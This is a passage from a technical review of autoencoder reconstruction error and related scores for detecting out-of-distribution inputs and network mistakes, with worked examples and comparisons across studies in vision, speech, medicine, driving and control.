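Every OOD image in these tests came from a different collection than the training images, so the tests do not show whether reconstruction error at early layers is best for detecting fog, blur or noise. The team also tuned the methods with another OOD collection, Tiny ImageNet. A shorter version of the work, *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-Of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2022), repeats many of the same numbers, so it does not independently confirm the results. It also omits the CIFAR-100 layer nearest the output and renumbers the others, so the layer numbers in the two versions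 do not match.

### Why a layer chosen on OOD examples looks too good

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019), Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues argued against using the penultimate layer. They argued that it groups the familiar data into a separate cluster for each class, while a suitable early layer keeps all the familiar data in one group. This could matter for autoencoders too, since they may accurately reconstruct unfamiliar inputs that lie between clusters.

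One detector drew a boundary around the activations that familiar images produced in a single layer. The researchers tested every layer and chose the one that gave the fewest detection errors on familiar test images and one OOD collection. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the thirteenth residual layer was best for each of the four OOD collections. On Tiny ImageNet, the detector had an FPR95 of 7.9%, compared with 36.2% for softmax confidence.

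However, the team chose the layer using Tiny ImageNet and the same familiar test images that they used for the final score. This favours the chosen layer even if it has no real advantage. Suppose a researcher tests ten layers that contain no signal, each on 100 familiar and 100 OOD images. Each AUROC then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the layers' results are independent and the researcher can choose whether high or low scores count as unfamiliar, the best of the ten will typically be about 57%.

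Guglielmo and Masana let their hypothetical detector choose whether high or low energy marked an image as OOD, because some layers gave OOD images lower energy than familiar ones. Their results show how well this score could work with a perfect choice of hidden layer. A working detector would have to fix both the layer and the direction in advance.

Larger test sets reduce the effect of chance, but a layer chosen using one kind of OOD input can still do poorly on another. Wang and colleagues tested the 2019 method after choosing its layer with iSUN, a collection of scene photographs. With a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, the method's AUROC was 79.8% on Tiny ImageNet but only 58.1% on plain-colour images. Their own detector, which combined all the layers, reached 96.7% on the plain-colour images.

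Artefacts in the OOD images may also make detection too easy. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including the one from 2019, often shrank large photographs with linear interpolation, which leaves jagged artefacts. With VGG-16 and CIFAR-10, the single-layer detector had an AUROC of 98.2% on scenes in the 2019 study but 88.0% in the later one, which used a smoother method. Other differences between the studies may have contributed to the drop, but early layers are especially likely to respond to such artefacts.

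Training the monitored network on OOD examples can give misleading results in the same way. Guglielmo and Masana retrained a CIFAR-10 network so that its hidden layers gave familiar images low energy and ImageNet photographs high energy. The AUROC on far OOD images rose from 84.9% to 98.5%, but classification accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.2%. On images with Gaussian blur, the retrained detector's AUROC was only 76.0%, compared with 89.8% for ordinary output scores.

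### Choosing layers from familiar data alone

Meza De la Jara and colleagues proposed a way to choose layers without OOD examples. They worked mainly with CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and measured its confidence that an image fits a description of one of the known classes. For each combination of layers, always including the last, they averaged the layers' confidence scores for a set of familiar images. They then sorted the averages into bins and calculated the entropy:

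H = −Σ p_b log p_b

Here p_b is the share of images in bin b. If half the images fall in each of two bins, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. If they are spread evenly over eight bins, it is log 8, or about 2.08. The team chose the combination with the lowest entropy, assuming that unfamiliar images are easier to recognise when the scores of familiar images are tightly grouped.

The team reports gains of up to 10% over earlier methods on far OOD benchmarks and more than 7% on near ones. For one version of CLIP, using the selected layers instead of the last one lowered the average FPR95 over four OOD collections from 45.6% to 29.0%. For another version, it also lowered the average but raised FPR95 on one collection of scenes from 37.4% to 45.6%. Fusing layers barely changed the results for ordinary supervised vision transformers, and adding too many layers made some larger networks worse.

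Low entropy doesn't guarantee a useful score, because a layer that gave every image the same score would have zero entropy and detect nothing. The result also depends on the number of histogram bins. When Rai and colleagues applied the rule to fewer than 1,000 familiar brain scans, changing this number altered the AUROC by up to 19.3%, so they averaged the entropy over histograms with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins.

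This made the choice more stable. With one medical network, the selected layers detected far OOD scans with an AUROC of 99.2%, compared with 8.6% for the last layer alone. On near OOD tissue images, the same method reached only 54.6%. With a second network it fell to 36.4%, below both chance and the last layer's 52.7%. Both teams applied the rule to confidence scores, so they did not test whether it would choose good layers for reconstruction error.

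An engineer can also add blur, fog or noise to held-out familiar images and check at which layers the reconstruction error rises. This is reasonable if the monitored network is likely to encounter those corruptions. It gives little evidence of which layers would detect new classes, and a layer that detects artificial fog may not be the best one for detecting real fog.

### Combining the errors of several layers

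The simplest alternative to choosing one layer is to train an autoencoder on each of several layers spread through the network. The engineer puts their errors on a common scale by subtracting each layer's average error on familiar inputs and dividing by the standard deviation.

The engineer can then use either the average or the largest of the standardised errors. The table shows how often each would catch an OOD input in a simplified case with four layers, independent and normally distributed errors, and thresholds that flag 5% of familiar inputs.

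| Effect of the OOD input | Largest error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the error at one layer by 4 standard deviations | 96% | 64% |
| Raises the error at all four layers by 1.5 standard deviations | 65% | 91% |

Taking the largest error across layers works better when a shift appears at only one layer, while averaging the errors works better when it appears weakly at many. The threshold must be set from the combined score, as it must when using the largest error over an image's positions. Errors at neighbouring layers usually rise and fall together, so the actual figures would differ from those calculated by assuming that layers are independent.

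Experiments with other scores support both taking the largest layer score and averaging across layers. Wang and colleagues used the largest score and reached an average AUROC of 93.7% with CIFAR-10 and 85.3% with CIFAR-100, compared with 91.6% and 83.7% for the best single layer. Karmacharya and colleagues compared several ways to combine layers and recommend a plain average as the default. Other weights sometimes did better on one type of shift, but choosing them would require expert knowledge or examples of that shift. For the vision transformer, adding earlier layers to the last one improved SAID's AUROC on every OOD collection. SAID averaged 92.4% on new classes, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other methods. For a ResNet-50, it led by only 0.3 points, 89.6% to 89.3%.

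Combining layers can also fail. Guglielmo and Masana reduced each layer to a single number, its energy, and trained a small variational autoencoder to reconstruct the resulting list. The autoencoder's reconstruction error had an AUROC of 81.8% on near OOD images and 86.2% on far ones, compared with 87.6% and 91.2% for the output scores alone. A nearest-neighbour score on the same list did slightly better but was still worse than the output scores on average. Reducing a layer to one number may discard too much information, so training a separate autoencoder for each layer might still work.

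Separate autoencoders take more compute to train and run, so it makes sense to start with a few widely spaced layers. Keeping each autoencoder's error can also help explain an alarm. A high error only at early layers suggests a change in the camera, lighting or image quality, while a high error only at late layers suggests unfamiliar content. The drawings in ImageNet-R show that this pattern is only a clue, so someone still needs to look at the image.

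## Does high reconstruction error go with wrong outputs?

High reconstruction error can go with wrong outputs, but the strength of the link depends on how badly unfamiliar inputs affect the monitored network. In a 1992 driving experiment, reconstruction error and steering error rose and fell together. In a 2016 speech experiment, a reconstruction-based detector found unfamiliar recordings that the network handled almost as well as familiar ones. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss the network's mistakes on familiar inputs, so some newer methods combine reconstruction with the network's own outputs.

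### The steering network of 1992

Pomerleau's network chose a steering direction from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. Pomerleau added a second set of outputs that reconstructed the image, and trained the network on both tasks at once. Both sets of outputs used the same few hidden units, which form the network's internal representation. The network trained for about three minutes on several hundred images while a person drove a quarter to half a mile.

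The test covered a quarter mile of road that began as a single-lane path and became a two-lane street. The network had not been trained on two-lane roads or forks. Pomerleau compared the reconstruction error, 1 − ρ, with the steering error, the difference in curvature between the network's turn and a person's. The correlation between the two errors along the road was 0.92.

Pomerleau attributed this to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training situations. The hidden units had learned to encode the position and orientation of road edges and lane markers, which the network also uses to steer. They could not encode a road with a different number of lanes, so both the reconstruction and the steering were wrong.

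This explanation may not apply to detectors with a separate autoencoder. Pomerleau worried that reconstructing irrelevant details could make the network steer worse, though the tests showed no such effect. Giving steering and reconstruction separate hidden units would be one remedy, but Pomerleau did not know whether reconstruction error would then still predict steering mistakes. Most later detectors separate the two tasks in a similar way.

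The figure of 0.92 also comes from one stretch of road with one large change in it, and a single change can produce a high correlation. Suppose half the images show each kind of road, and the two errors are unrelated within each half. If both errors are higher on the two-lane road by seven times their usual spread, the correlation over the whole stretch is

(7²/4) / (7²/4 + 1) ≈ 0.92

The experiment is therefore good evidence that reconstruction error rose when the road changed and the steering got worse, but weaker evidence that it could identify the worst steering decisions on a single type of road.

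The vehicle used reconstruction error in several ways. It drove faster when the error was lower. When a rough map showed an intersection ahead, a sharp rise in the error indicated that the vehicle had reached it. This second use requires only that the intersection be unfamiliar, so it would work even if the network steered through it perfectly.

Pomerleau also ran networks in parallel, each trained on a different road, and steered with the one that had the lowest reconstruction error. The vehicle drove this way on one-lane, two-lane and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. High error in every network could indicate that none of them suited the road.

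### Speech that the network still recognised

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a related design on speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their classifier took 11 short slices of a recording and identified the speech sound in the middle one. They added a decoder that reconstructed the input from the classifier's internal representation, and a scorer that used the reconstruction to estimate how normal the input was.

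The scorer was trained on clean recordings and on recordings with artificial noise added, so its training data included abnormal inputs. Its results therefore do not show how well reconstruction error works after training on familiar data alone. The test noises differed from the training noises and included cars, restaurants, airports and crowds of voices. Recordings of Chinese speech were another OOD set.

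The scorer detected these recordings with an average AUROC of 97%, compared with 80% for softmax confidence. The AUROC rose from 70% to 98% for car noise and from 68% to 95% for restaurant noise. But the noise hardly affected the classifier, which misclassified 29.69% of the slices in the ordinary test recordings and an average of 30.43% in the noisy ones.

A detector like this can be excellent at finding noise but barely help a user find the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a user has equal numbers of ordinary and noisy slices and flags exactly the noisy ones. The flagged slices would include 50.6% of the classifier's mistakes, compared with 50% if the user flagged half the slices at random. The classifier would be right on about 70% of the flagged slices.

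Softmax confidence scored low at OOD detection because accuracy, and therefore confidence, barely changed. This is a fault in an OOD detector but not in a detector of mistakes. In separate tests on images, softmax confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported results for the decoder and scorer only on OOD detection, and argued that it may be important to recognise an unfamiliar input even if it does not greatly confuse the network.

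### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Suppose a network gets 5% of 900 familiar inputs wrong and 40% of 100 OOD inputs wrong, for a total of 45 + 40 = 85 mistakes. A perfect OOD detector would flag only the 100 OOD inputs. It would catch 40 of the 85 mistakes, or 47%, and the other 60 inputs it flagged would be ones the network got right.

Its AUROC for OOD detection is 100%. For a detector that only flags or accepts, the AUROC for error detection is

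(1 + share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged) / 2

which here is (1 + 40/85 − 60/915)/2, or about 70%. The alarms still carry information, because a flagged answer is eight times as likely to be wrong as an accepted one. How much information they carry depends on the network's error rate on the OOD inputs:

| Error rate on OOD inputs | All mistakes | Mistakes caught | Needless alarms | AUROC for errors |
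|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, the same as on familiar inputs | 50 | 5 | 95 | 50% |
| 40% | 85 | 40 | 60 | 70% |
| 100%, as with new classes | 145 | 100 | 0 | 84% |

The first row resembles the speech experiment. The last row represents semantic shift, where every alarm flags a wrong output but the detector still misses the 45 mistakes on familiar inputs.

An actual autoencoder would do worse. Suppose it flags 80 of the 100 OOD inputs and 5% of the familiar ones, and within each group it flags mistakes and correct outputs at the same rate. In the 40% case, it raises 125 alarms and catches about 34 of the 85 mistakes. It could do better if its reconstruction error were higher on the inputs that the network gets wrong within either group, but tests of OOD detection don't measure this.

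Guérin and colleagues made the same kind of calculation with real classifiers. They used two network designs, a DenseNet and a ResNet, and three collections of familiar images, each paired with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes that make a network fail. In each of the 54 tests, they simulated a perfect OOD detector and counted how many of the network's mistakes it flagged.

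In tests with new classes, every image the perfect detector flagged was one the network had misclassified, but in the median test it caught less than 93% of the network's mistakes. The mistakes it missed were on familiar images. Under covariate shift and adversarial attacks, it missed a larger share of the mistakes and also flagged many images the network had classified correctly.

The strength of the shift also matters. One ResNet in the study classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Doubling the brightness reduced its accuracy to 80.4%, and quadrupling it reduced accuracy to 37.9%. If half the images were ordinary and half brightened, a perfect OOD detector would flag all the brightened images and only the brightened ones. At double brightness, it would catch 76% of the ResNet's mistakes, but only 20% of the images it flagged would be misclassified. At quadruple brightness,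 those figures would be 91% and 62%.

The team also compared six existing detectors, none of which used reconstruction, and found that they ranked differently at catching mistakes than at detecting OOD inputs. The *Outside the Box* detector caught the largest share of mistakes, which was not expected from the OOD results. An engineer who picks a detector by its OOD scores may therefore pick the wrong one for catching mistakes.

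### Which target should a detector have?

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge detectors by whether they catch the network's mistakes. It is often unclear whether an image is OOD. For example, the network still correctly classifies four in five of the photographs brightened by a factor of 2. Anyone who has the correct label can tell whether an answer is wrong, and test sets come with labels, so counting mistakes takes little extra work.

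Dario and colleagues propose measuring how many dangerous inputs a detector removes, how many it misses, and how many safe inputs it rejects. In the example with 85 mistakes, these counts are 40, 45 and 60. They also classify detectors by the data they use. An alarm based on the monitored network's activations does not distinguish an unusual input from an ordinary one that the network has processed incorrectly. Dario and colleagues therefore want all detectors that use activations to be judged on how well they detect the network's mistakes. This includes autoencoders that reconstruct activations, but not those that reconstruct photographs.

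A detector can also use the network's mistakes on its training images. In *SENA*, Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023) recorded the penultimate-layer activations of both correctly and wrongly classified training images. For each class, their detector keeps a representative tenth of the activations from correctly classified images and measures a new input's average distance from them. It sets its threshold in the range where the distances for correctly and wrongly classified images overlap.

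The team counted an alarm as correct only if the network's answer was wrong. They scored the detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when alarms and mistakes agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, SENA scored 0.80 when the new images were scenes, compared with 0.52 for softmax confidence. When the new images came from CIFAR-100, which is more similar to CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.38 and 0.27. *Outside the Box* had the same average rank as SENA over 16 tests with new classes, so SENA's use of the network's mistakes did not give it a clear advantage in those tests.

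There is also a good case for OOD detection. When inputs belong to new classes, flagging every OOD input is right. Under covariate shift, a right answer may be luck. Suppose thick fog completely hides the animal in 100 photographs, the cat-and-dog classifier guesses, and the detector flags them all. About 50 guesses will be right, and those 50 alarms would count as needless if we scored the detector only on catching mistakes, even though nobody should have relied on any of the 100 answers.

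In light fog, by contrast, the classifier may be right 95 times out of 100 because the animal is still visible. We can't tell the two cases apart from a single right answer, but we can from the accuracy over many similar photographs. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that fits this idea, under which a set of images is OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. But that definition applies to sets, and a detector has to judge one input at a time.

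Another argument for OOD detection is that engineers don't know in advance what the error rate will be on an unknown shift. They can measure the error rate on familiar inputs with a test set and decide beforehand whether, say, 5% is acceptable. Anyone building a benchmark that counts mistakes has to choose which shifts to include and in what proportions, and in the table above this choice alone moves the same detector's AUROC from 50% to 84%.

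Whether an alarm should target wrong outputs or unfamiliar inputs depends partly on how people will respond to it. If a doctor has to check every flagged case, alarms on right answers waste the doctor's time. But an engineer collecting images for retraining may want unfamiliar ones even when the network classified them correctly.

### Combining the error with confidence

Reconstruction error and softmax confidence cover different mistakes, so an engineer may want to use both. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, combine them into an estimate of the probability that a classifier's answer is right. They start from the inequality

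P(right) ≥ P(right, given that the input is familiar) × P(familiar)

The right-hand side leaves out the chance that the network is right about an unfamiliar input. This omission has no effect under semantic shift, where that chance is zero, but it makes the estimate too pessimistic under covariate shift. In the example with 100 OOD inputs, the product would be 0 for every input even if it were estimated perfectly, although the network gets 60 of them right.

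Softmax confidence supplies the first factor. For the second, Pohland and Tomlin train an autoencoder on the classifier's training images, with an encoder built like the classifier. They measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the reconstruction error for each class on held-out images. The score is

p_top · Σ_c p_c [1 − Φ((ℓ − 2μ_c)/σ_c − z)]

Here ℓ is the reconstruction error of the new input, p_c is the softmax probability of class c, p_top is the largest of these probabilities, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The sum weights each class by its probability because the true class is not available to the detector.

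Suppose μ is 10 and σ is 2 for both cats and dogs, z is 0, and the classifier is 95% confident. An input with an error of 10 gets a score of 0.95. An error of 20, twice the average, lowers the score to 0.475, and an error of 24 lowers it to about 0.02.

The constant z shifts the point at which the score starts to fall. Pohland and Tomlin choose it so that the average score on held-out familiar images is as close as possible to the classifier's accuracy on those images. If the classifier averages 95% confidence but only 90% accuracy, the reconstruction factor has to lower the average score toward 90%. Because z is fitted to familiar images, a score of 0.6 on OOD inputs does not guarantee that the network will be right on 60% of them.

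The team tested the method on three sets of images for robot navigation. In the lunar set, the OOD images contained astronauts and buildings, which were absent from training. In the road-sign set, the OOD images showed 20 km/h speed limits, a class absent from training. In the park set, the OOD images came from the area around a pavilion. The team also altered the saturation, contrast, brightness, pixelation or noise of familiar images, and grouped the alterations by the network's accuracy on the altered images. Each table cell gives the AUROC for softmax confidence, then for PaRCE.

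| Images | Right against wrong answers | Right answers against OOD images | Alterations leaving accuracy above 90% against those leaving it below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 91% / 87% | 76% / 99% | 57% / 83% |
| Road signs | 97% / 97% | 94% / 94% | 80% / 87% |
| Park | 67% / 58% | 69% / 98% | 57% / 87% |

Adding reconstruction error greatly improved OOD detection on the moon and park images. It did not help separate right from wrong answers on familiar images, and it made the separation worse on two of the three sets. Pohland and Tomlin acknowledge that their method is generally not the best at this task. On the park set, simply rescaling the softmax scores reached 87%.

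The road signs gained almost nothing in the first two columns. A 20 km/h sign looks much like other speed limit signs, so the autoencoder probably reconstructed it well.

The last column is the most encouraging for a link between reconstruction and mistakes, because the method gave lower scores to the alterations that harmed the classifier more. But this comparison groups images by the classifier's average accuracy on each alteration, so it does not test whether the score identifies the individual images that the classifier gets wrong. The two groups' scores also overlapped heavily. A threshold that caught 95% of the images with the more harmful alterations would also have flagged 68% to 77% of those with the milder ones.

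### Comparing the outputs for an input and its copy

Reconstruction error includes every difference between an input and its copy, even differences that don't affect the monitored network. In *Securing Deep Learning Models with Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection*, Kühne, März and Gühmann (2021) instead run the monitored network on both the input and the copy, and raise an alarm if the predicted classes differ. This method needs no threshold, but it requires running the monitored network twice.

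In the earlier line example, the autoencoder turns (3, −1) into (1, 1), with a squared error of 8. A network that adds the two coordinates outputs 2 for both points, so comparing its outputs raises no alarm. A network that subtracts the second coordinate from the first outputs 4 for the input and 0 for the copy. The reconstruction error is the same in both cases, but the autoencoder's change affects only the second network's output.

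The team tested the method on handwritten digits with random noise. The following table is calculated from the outcomes that they report.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Network's error rate | Share of mistakes flagged | Share of alarms that were correct | Error rate on accepted digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 68% | 13% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 77% | 19% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.0% | 88% | 35% | 1.4% |

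Most alarms were needless, because the autoencoder often changed a digit that the network had classified correctly. But the error rate on accepted digits stayed low as the noise increased. With the strongest noise, the method accepted 77% of the digits. A threshold on reconstruction error that accepted 90% of the training digits rejected all of these digits, although the network classified 91% of them correctly.

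A similar difference appeared in recordings of articulated words in 25 classes. With the strongest noise, the threshold again rejected every recording. According to the paper's results table, the output comparison accepted 89% of them, with an error rate of 1.5%. The paper's text lists the share accepted as 70%.

The method fails when the network gives the same wrong answer for an input and the autoencoder's copy of it. This is more likely to happen by chance when there are few classes, so Kühne and colleagues used only time series with at least six. Time-reversing one channel of a pen-stroke recording still led to an error rate of 73% on the accepted inputs, with ten possible classes. Agreement also isn't evidence of correctness when the copy is very accurate. If an autoencoder reproduced every input exactly, the outputs would always agree and the detector would never raise an alarm.

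For networks that predict a number, Kühne and colleagues estimate the size of the mistake from the difference between the two outputs. Their network predicted a temperature inside a catalytic converter, and they multiplied the difference by 1.16, a factor fitted on ordinary data. The average gap between the estimated and actual mistake was 0.63 on clean data and 0.67 with noise of 10 °C. It rose to 1.26 when one sensor's readings arrived two seconds late. The delayed readings probably still resembled the autoencoder's training data.

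*Foundation VAEs for 3D CT Reconstruction, Augmentation, and Generation* (May 2026) shows how broad training can undermine this approach. It applied the same kind of comparison to software that marks organs in CT scans, using autoencoders trained on ordinary video and never adapted to medical images. The software marked nearly the same regions in the scans and in the autoencoders' copies. That is useful for compressing scans, which was the aim, but it would be a serious problem for a detector, which would raise few alarms on CT scans even though they are very different from ordinary video. Pomerleau's condition that training be narrow applies here too.

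### Recent tests in medicine, climate science and driving

Recent work has clarified why reconstruction error and mistakes can come apart, though much of it still tests OOD detection or a different measure of unfamiliarity. Xu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction*, studied a classifier that detects glaucoma in photographs of the eye. A decoder reconstructs the photograph from the classifier's internal representation. The team describes the resulting error as a sum:

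reconstruction error = information loss + real uncertainty

Information is lost because the classifier discards details it does not need. Blood vessels are hard to reconstruct and produce large errors, but the diagnosis depends mainly on the optic disc and cup, a bright round region where the optic nerve meets the eye. A photograph with unusually prominent vessels could therefore have a high reconstruction error and still be diagnosed correctly.

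The team's remedy uses two decoders, one that reconstructs the input from the classifier's last block of layers and one that reconstructs it from the block before. The score is the difference between the reconstructions. If both decoders fail to reproduce the same vessels, those vessels largely cancel out, and the remaining difference reflects only the last block.

On eye photographs from another collection, PAPILA, this score had an AUROC of 87%, compared with 38% for a measure based on the softmax probabilities. But ordinary reconstruction error from the last block reached 86%, so most of the advantage did not come from the second decoder. All these figures are for OOD detection, and Xu and colleagues do not report whether high scores went with wrong diagnoses.

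Other medical tests do count failures. In *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), for example, disagreement between five versions of a network detected badly marked structures in scans with an AUROC of 92% to 94%, but it could not detect structures that the networks missed entirely.

In climate science, *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) compared the distance between training and test distributions with the growth in error for networks that imitate climate simulations. The correlation was 0.57 for the region between 30 and 60 degrees north, but only 0.21 for networks trained on data from September to November. Although these figures describe whole groups of inputs, where individual variation averages out, they are far below the 0.92 found in the driving experiment and closer to the correlations below 0.5 that Ziomek and colleagues found for single inputs.

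*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, September 2026) measured the link frame by frame in a network that maps the surrounding lanes from seven cameras. It counted a frame as a failure if the lanes were misplaced by more than half a metre on average. To measure how unusual a frame's internal representation was, it used PCA to reduce the representation to 128 numbers, then estimated how common such numbers were in the training data.

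The AUROC for detecting failures was between 64% and 73%, depending on the representation. The best version flagged 16% of the frames. The average lane error was 0.66 metres in those frames and 0.47 metres in the rest, so the maps were modestly worse in flagged frames.

This score is computed from the part of the representation that PCA keeps, whereas reconstruction error measures the part that PCA leaves out. The result shows that unfamiliar representations inside a driving network can accompany real mistakes, but not how well an autoencoder would have detected those mistakes.

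Advani and colleagues then trained small networks on the same kinds of representation to predict the failures directly. These networks reached 78%, so the representations contained information about mistakes that a measure of unfamiliarity did not use. Unlike an autoencoder, the networks needed examples of failures for training. A monitor that used only the finished map reached 82.5%, and adding the internal representations did not clearly improve it.

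## Does the autoencoder do better than simpler signals?

An autoencoder's reconstruction error usually does no better than simpler signals when used alone. In the few tests that include it, it is a middling or weak detector, and scores that need no second network often beat it. It is more useful when added to a classifier's own scores, because it catches some unfamiliar inputs that those scores miss, though PCA can provide much of the same benefit. An autoencoder makes the most sense when the monitored network produces no class scores, or when PCA fits the familiar data poorly.

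### A direct comparison in a landing game

*OOD-RL-Bench* compares eight detectors on a program that has learned to land a simulated spacecraft. At each step the program receives eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none. The team fitted every detector to 30 normal flights. They then introduced each of nine kinds of fault in 20 other flights. The faults included noisy sensors, delayed readings and a stuck engine command.

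Some detectors' scores drift upward during a flight even when nothing is wrong, so the team compared each score after a fault with the score at the same step of a fault-free flight. Under this fairer comparison, one detector's average AUROC fell from 90.1% to 53.9%. The table lists the six best detectors. The delay is the average number of steps between the fault and the first alarm, with 334 steps recorded when no alarm came.

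| Detector | What raises its score | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | The next state differs from what several networks predict | 87.4% | 272 |
| Time-series features | Averages, slopes and similar statistics of recent steps are unusual | 83.9% | 49 |
| Kernel density | Few training examples lie nearby | 73.0% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several networks make different predictions | 72.0% | 132 |
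| Autoencoder | The reconstruction error is large | 70.5% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | The input is far from the training average | 64.9% | 109 |

The autoencoder came fifth and was not the best detector of any fault. Two of the detectors that ranked above it, time-series features and kernel density, don't involve training a network. Kernel density has an advantage here because each state contains only eight numbers. It becomes less reliable and needs more computation as states get larger, so the result is weak evidence about images.

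The dynamics model did best on four of the nine faults because it checks whether each state follows from the previous state and action. When readings arrive late, each one looks normal by itself, so an autoencoder that reconstructs one state at a time can't detect the delay. But the dynamics model was slow to raise an alarm because its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal flights. The autoencoder and ensemble disagreement scored about the same on both measures, but the autoencoder needs only one network.

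These results come from one simulated task and one trained program. The autoencoder reconstructed flight records rather than the program's internal activations. The test counted faults whether or not they made the landing worse.

### Energy

A classifier, unlike the landing program, produces class scores that can help detect unfamiliar inputs. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses these scores, instead of a hidden layer's activations, to compute the energy, −log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ). Higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Unlike softmax confidence, energy depends on the overall level of the scores as well as the differences between them. For example, scores of (4, 1) and (14, 11) both give 95% confidence, but their energies are −4.05 and −14.05.

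For a network trained on CIFAR-10, replacing softmax confidence with energy cut the average FPR95 over six out-of-distribution datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and the AUROC on textures fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because adding the same number to every class score for an input changes its energy but not the training loss. Energy is also less reliable when a network tends to give some classes higher scores than others. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each class's average score on in-distribution inputs before computing the energy.

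### Distance to the nearest training examples

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the penultimate activations of the training images and measure how far a new image's activations are from them. The score is

r_k = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z is the new activation vector divided by its own length, and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest stored vector, scaled in the same way. The team used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this score does not assume that the activations of each class follow a normal distribution, and the team's statistical tests rejected that assumption.

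On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score had an average AUROC of 94.6% and an FPR95 of 29.2%. On the same network, the energy score had 93.1% and 38.0%, and the Mahalanobis distance had 86.5% and 37.9%.

Distance to stored examples can catch inputs that reconstruction error misses, such as (100, 100) in the earlier line example. But the version that Sun and colleagues use would miss this input too, because it divides each vector by its length, which turns (100, 100) and (1, 1) into the same vector. Skipping this scaling would avoid the problem, but they found it essential for good results on real activations.

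### ViM, a linear autoencoder combined with energy

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, fit PCA to the penultimate activations and measure r, the length of the residual that PCA cannot reproduce. They then add the energy:

score = αr − log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

The first term is a scaled reconstruction error, so ViM combines the linear form of the autoencoder method with a form of confidence. The constant α is the average top class score on training images divided by their average residual, which puts the two terms on similar scales without using any OOD examples.

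An equivalent way to compute ViM is to treat αr as the score of an extra class, "unfamiliar", and apply softmax. Suppose α is 2 and an image scores 4 for dog and 1 for cat. The extra class gets a probability of 11% if the residual is 1, 49% if it is 2, and 88% if it is 3. These are not literal probabilities, because α makes the extra class score about as high as the top class on an average training image, as it does here when the residual is 2.

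The team tested the residual alone on six ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the average AUROC over four OOD collections. The first three networks are convolutional and the others are transformers.

| Network | Softmax confidence | Energy | PCA residual alone | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.3% | 78.5% | 84.1% | 90.9% |
| RepVGG | 78.1% | 76.4% | 84.2% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-50d | 78.0% | 71.1% | 87.0% | 89.2% |
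| ViT | 89.4% | 94.9% | 92.9% | 96.2% |
| Swin | 87.6% | 87.8% | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| DeiT | 79.5% | 72.8% | 84.2% | 85.3% |

The autoencoder's residual alone beat energy, which is computed from the class scores, on five of the six networks. Combining the two raised the AUROC by 1.3 to 18.1 points over energy alone and by 1.1 to 6.8 points over the residual alone.

The averages combine very different results from individual collections. With BiT, the residual detected textures with an AUROC of 97.7%, compared with 81.1% for energy. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of species, the residual reached 76.8% and energy 84.5%. The iNaturalist images had the smallest average residual of the four collections, 4.65, compared with 8.16 for textures. The makers of ImageNet-O, another of the collections, selected its images because they fool OOD detectors. Energy reached 63.6% on it and the residual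 81.6%, so including this collection may favour the residual.

### More recent benchmarks

ViM still performs well against newer methods. In the July 2026 tests by Karmacharya and colleagues, it averaged an AUROC of 89.3% on new classes with both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. The nearest-neighbour score averaged 87.4% on the transformer and 87.2% on the ResNet-50. Energy averaged only 70.8% on the transformer but 87.1% on the ResNet-50.

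That last result is surprising, since energy had done well on a transformer of the same design in the ViM tests. On the three OOD collections used in both studies, energy's average AUROC fell from 96.4% in the earlier study to 79.0% in the later one, while ViM's fell only from 97.5% to 93.3%. The earlier transformer had first trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, which may explain the difference. An engineer who relies on energy alone therefore risks poor detection depending on how the network was trained, and adding the residual partly reduces that risk.

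*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores, including the reconstruction errors of PCA and kernel PCA, on networks trained on four collections of small images. It divided the OOD collections into near, middle and far groups, and used statistical tests to find which scores tied for first place.

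On a convolutional network, VGG-13, energy and similar scores did best on near collections, and scores based on distances and class boundaries did best on far ones. On fine-tuned vision transformers, reconstruction and residual scores were among the best at every distance. Kernel PCA's reconstruction error was among the best at middle distance for three of the four training collections, and the PCA residual and ViM did well on far collections. For finding wrong answers on familiar images, softmax confidence and related scores did best on both kinds of network.

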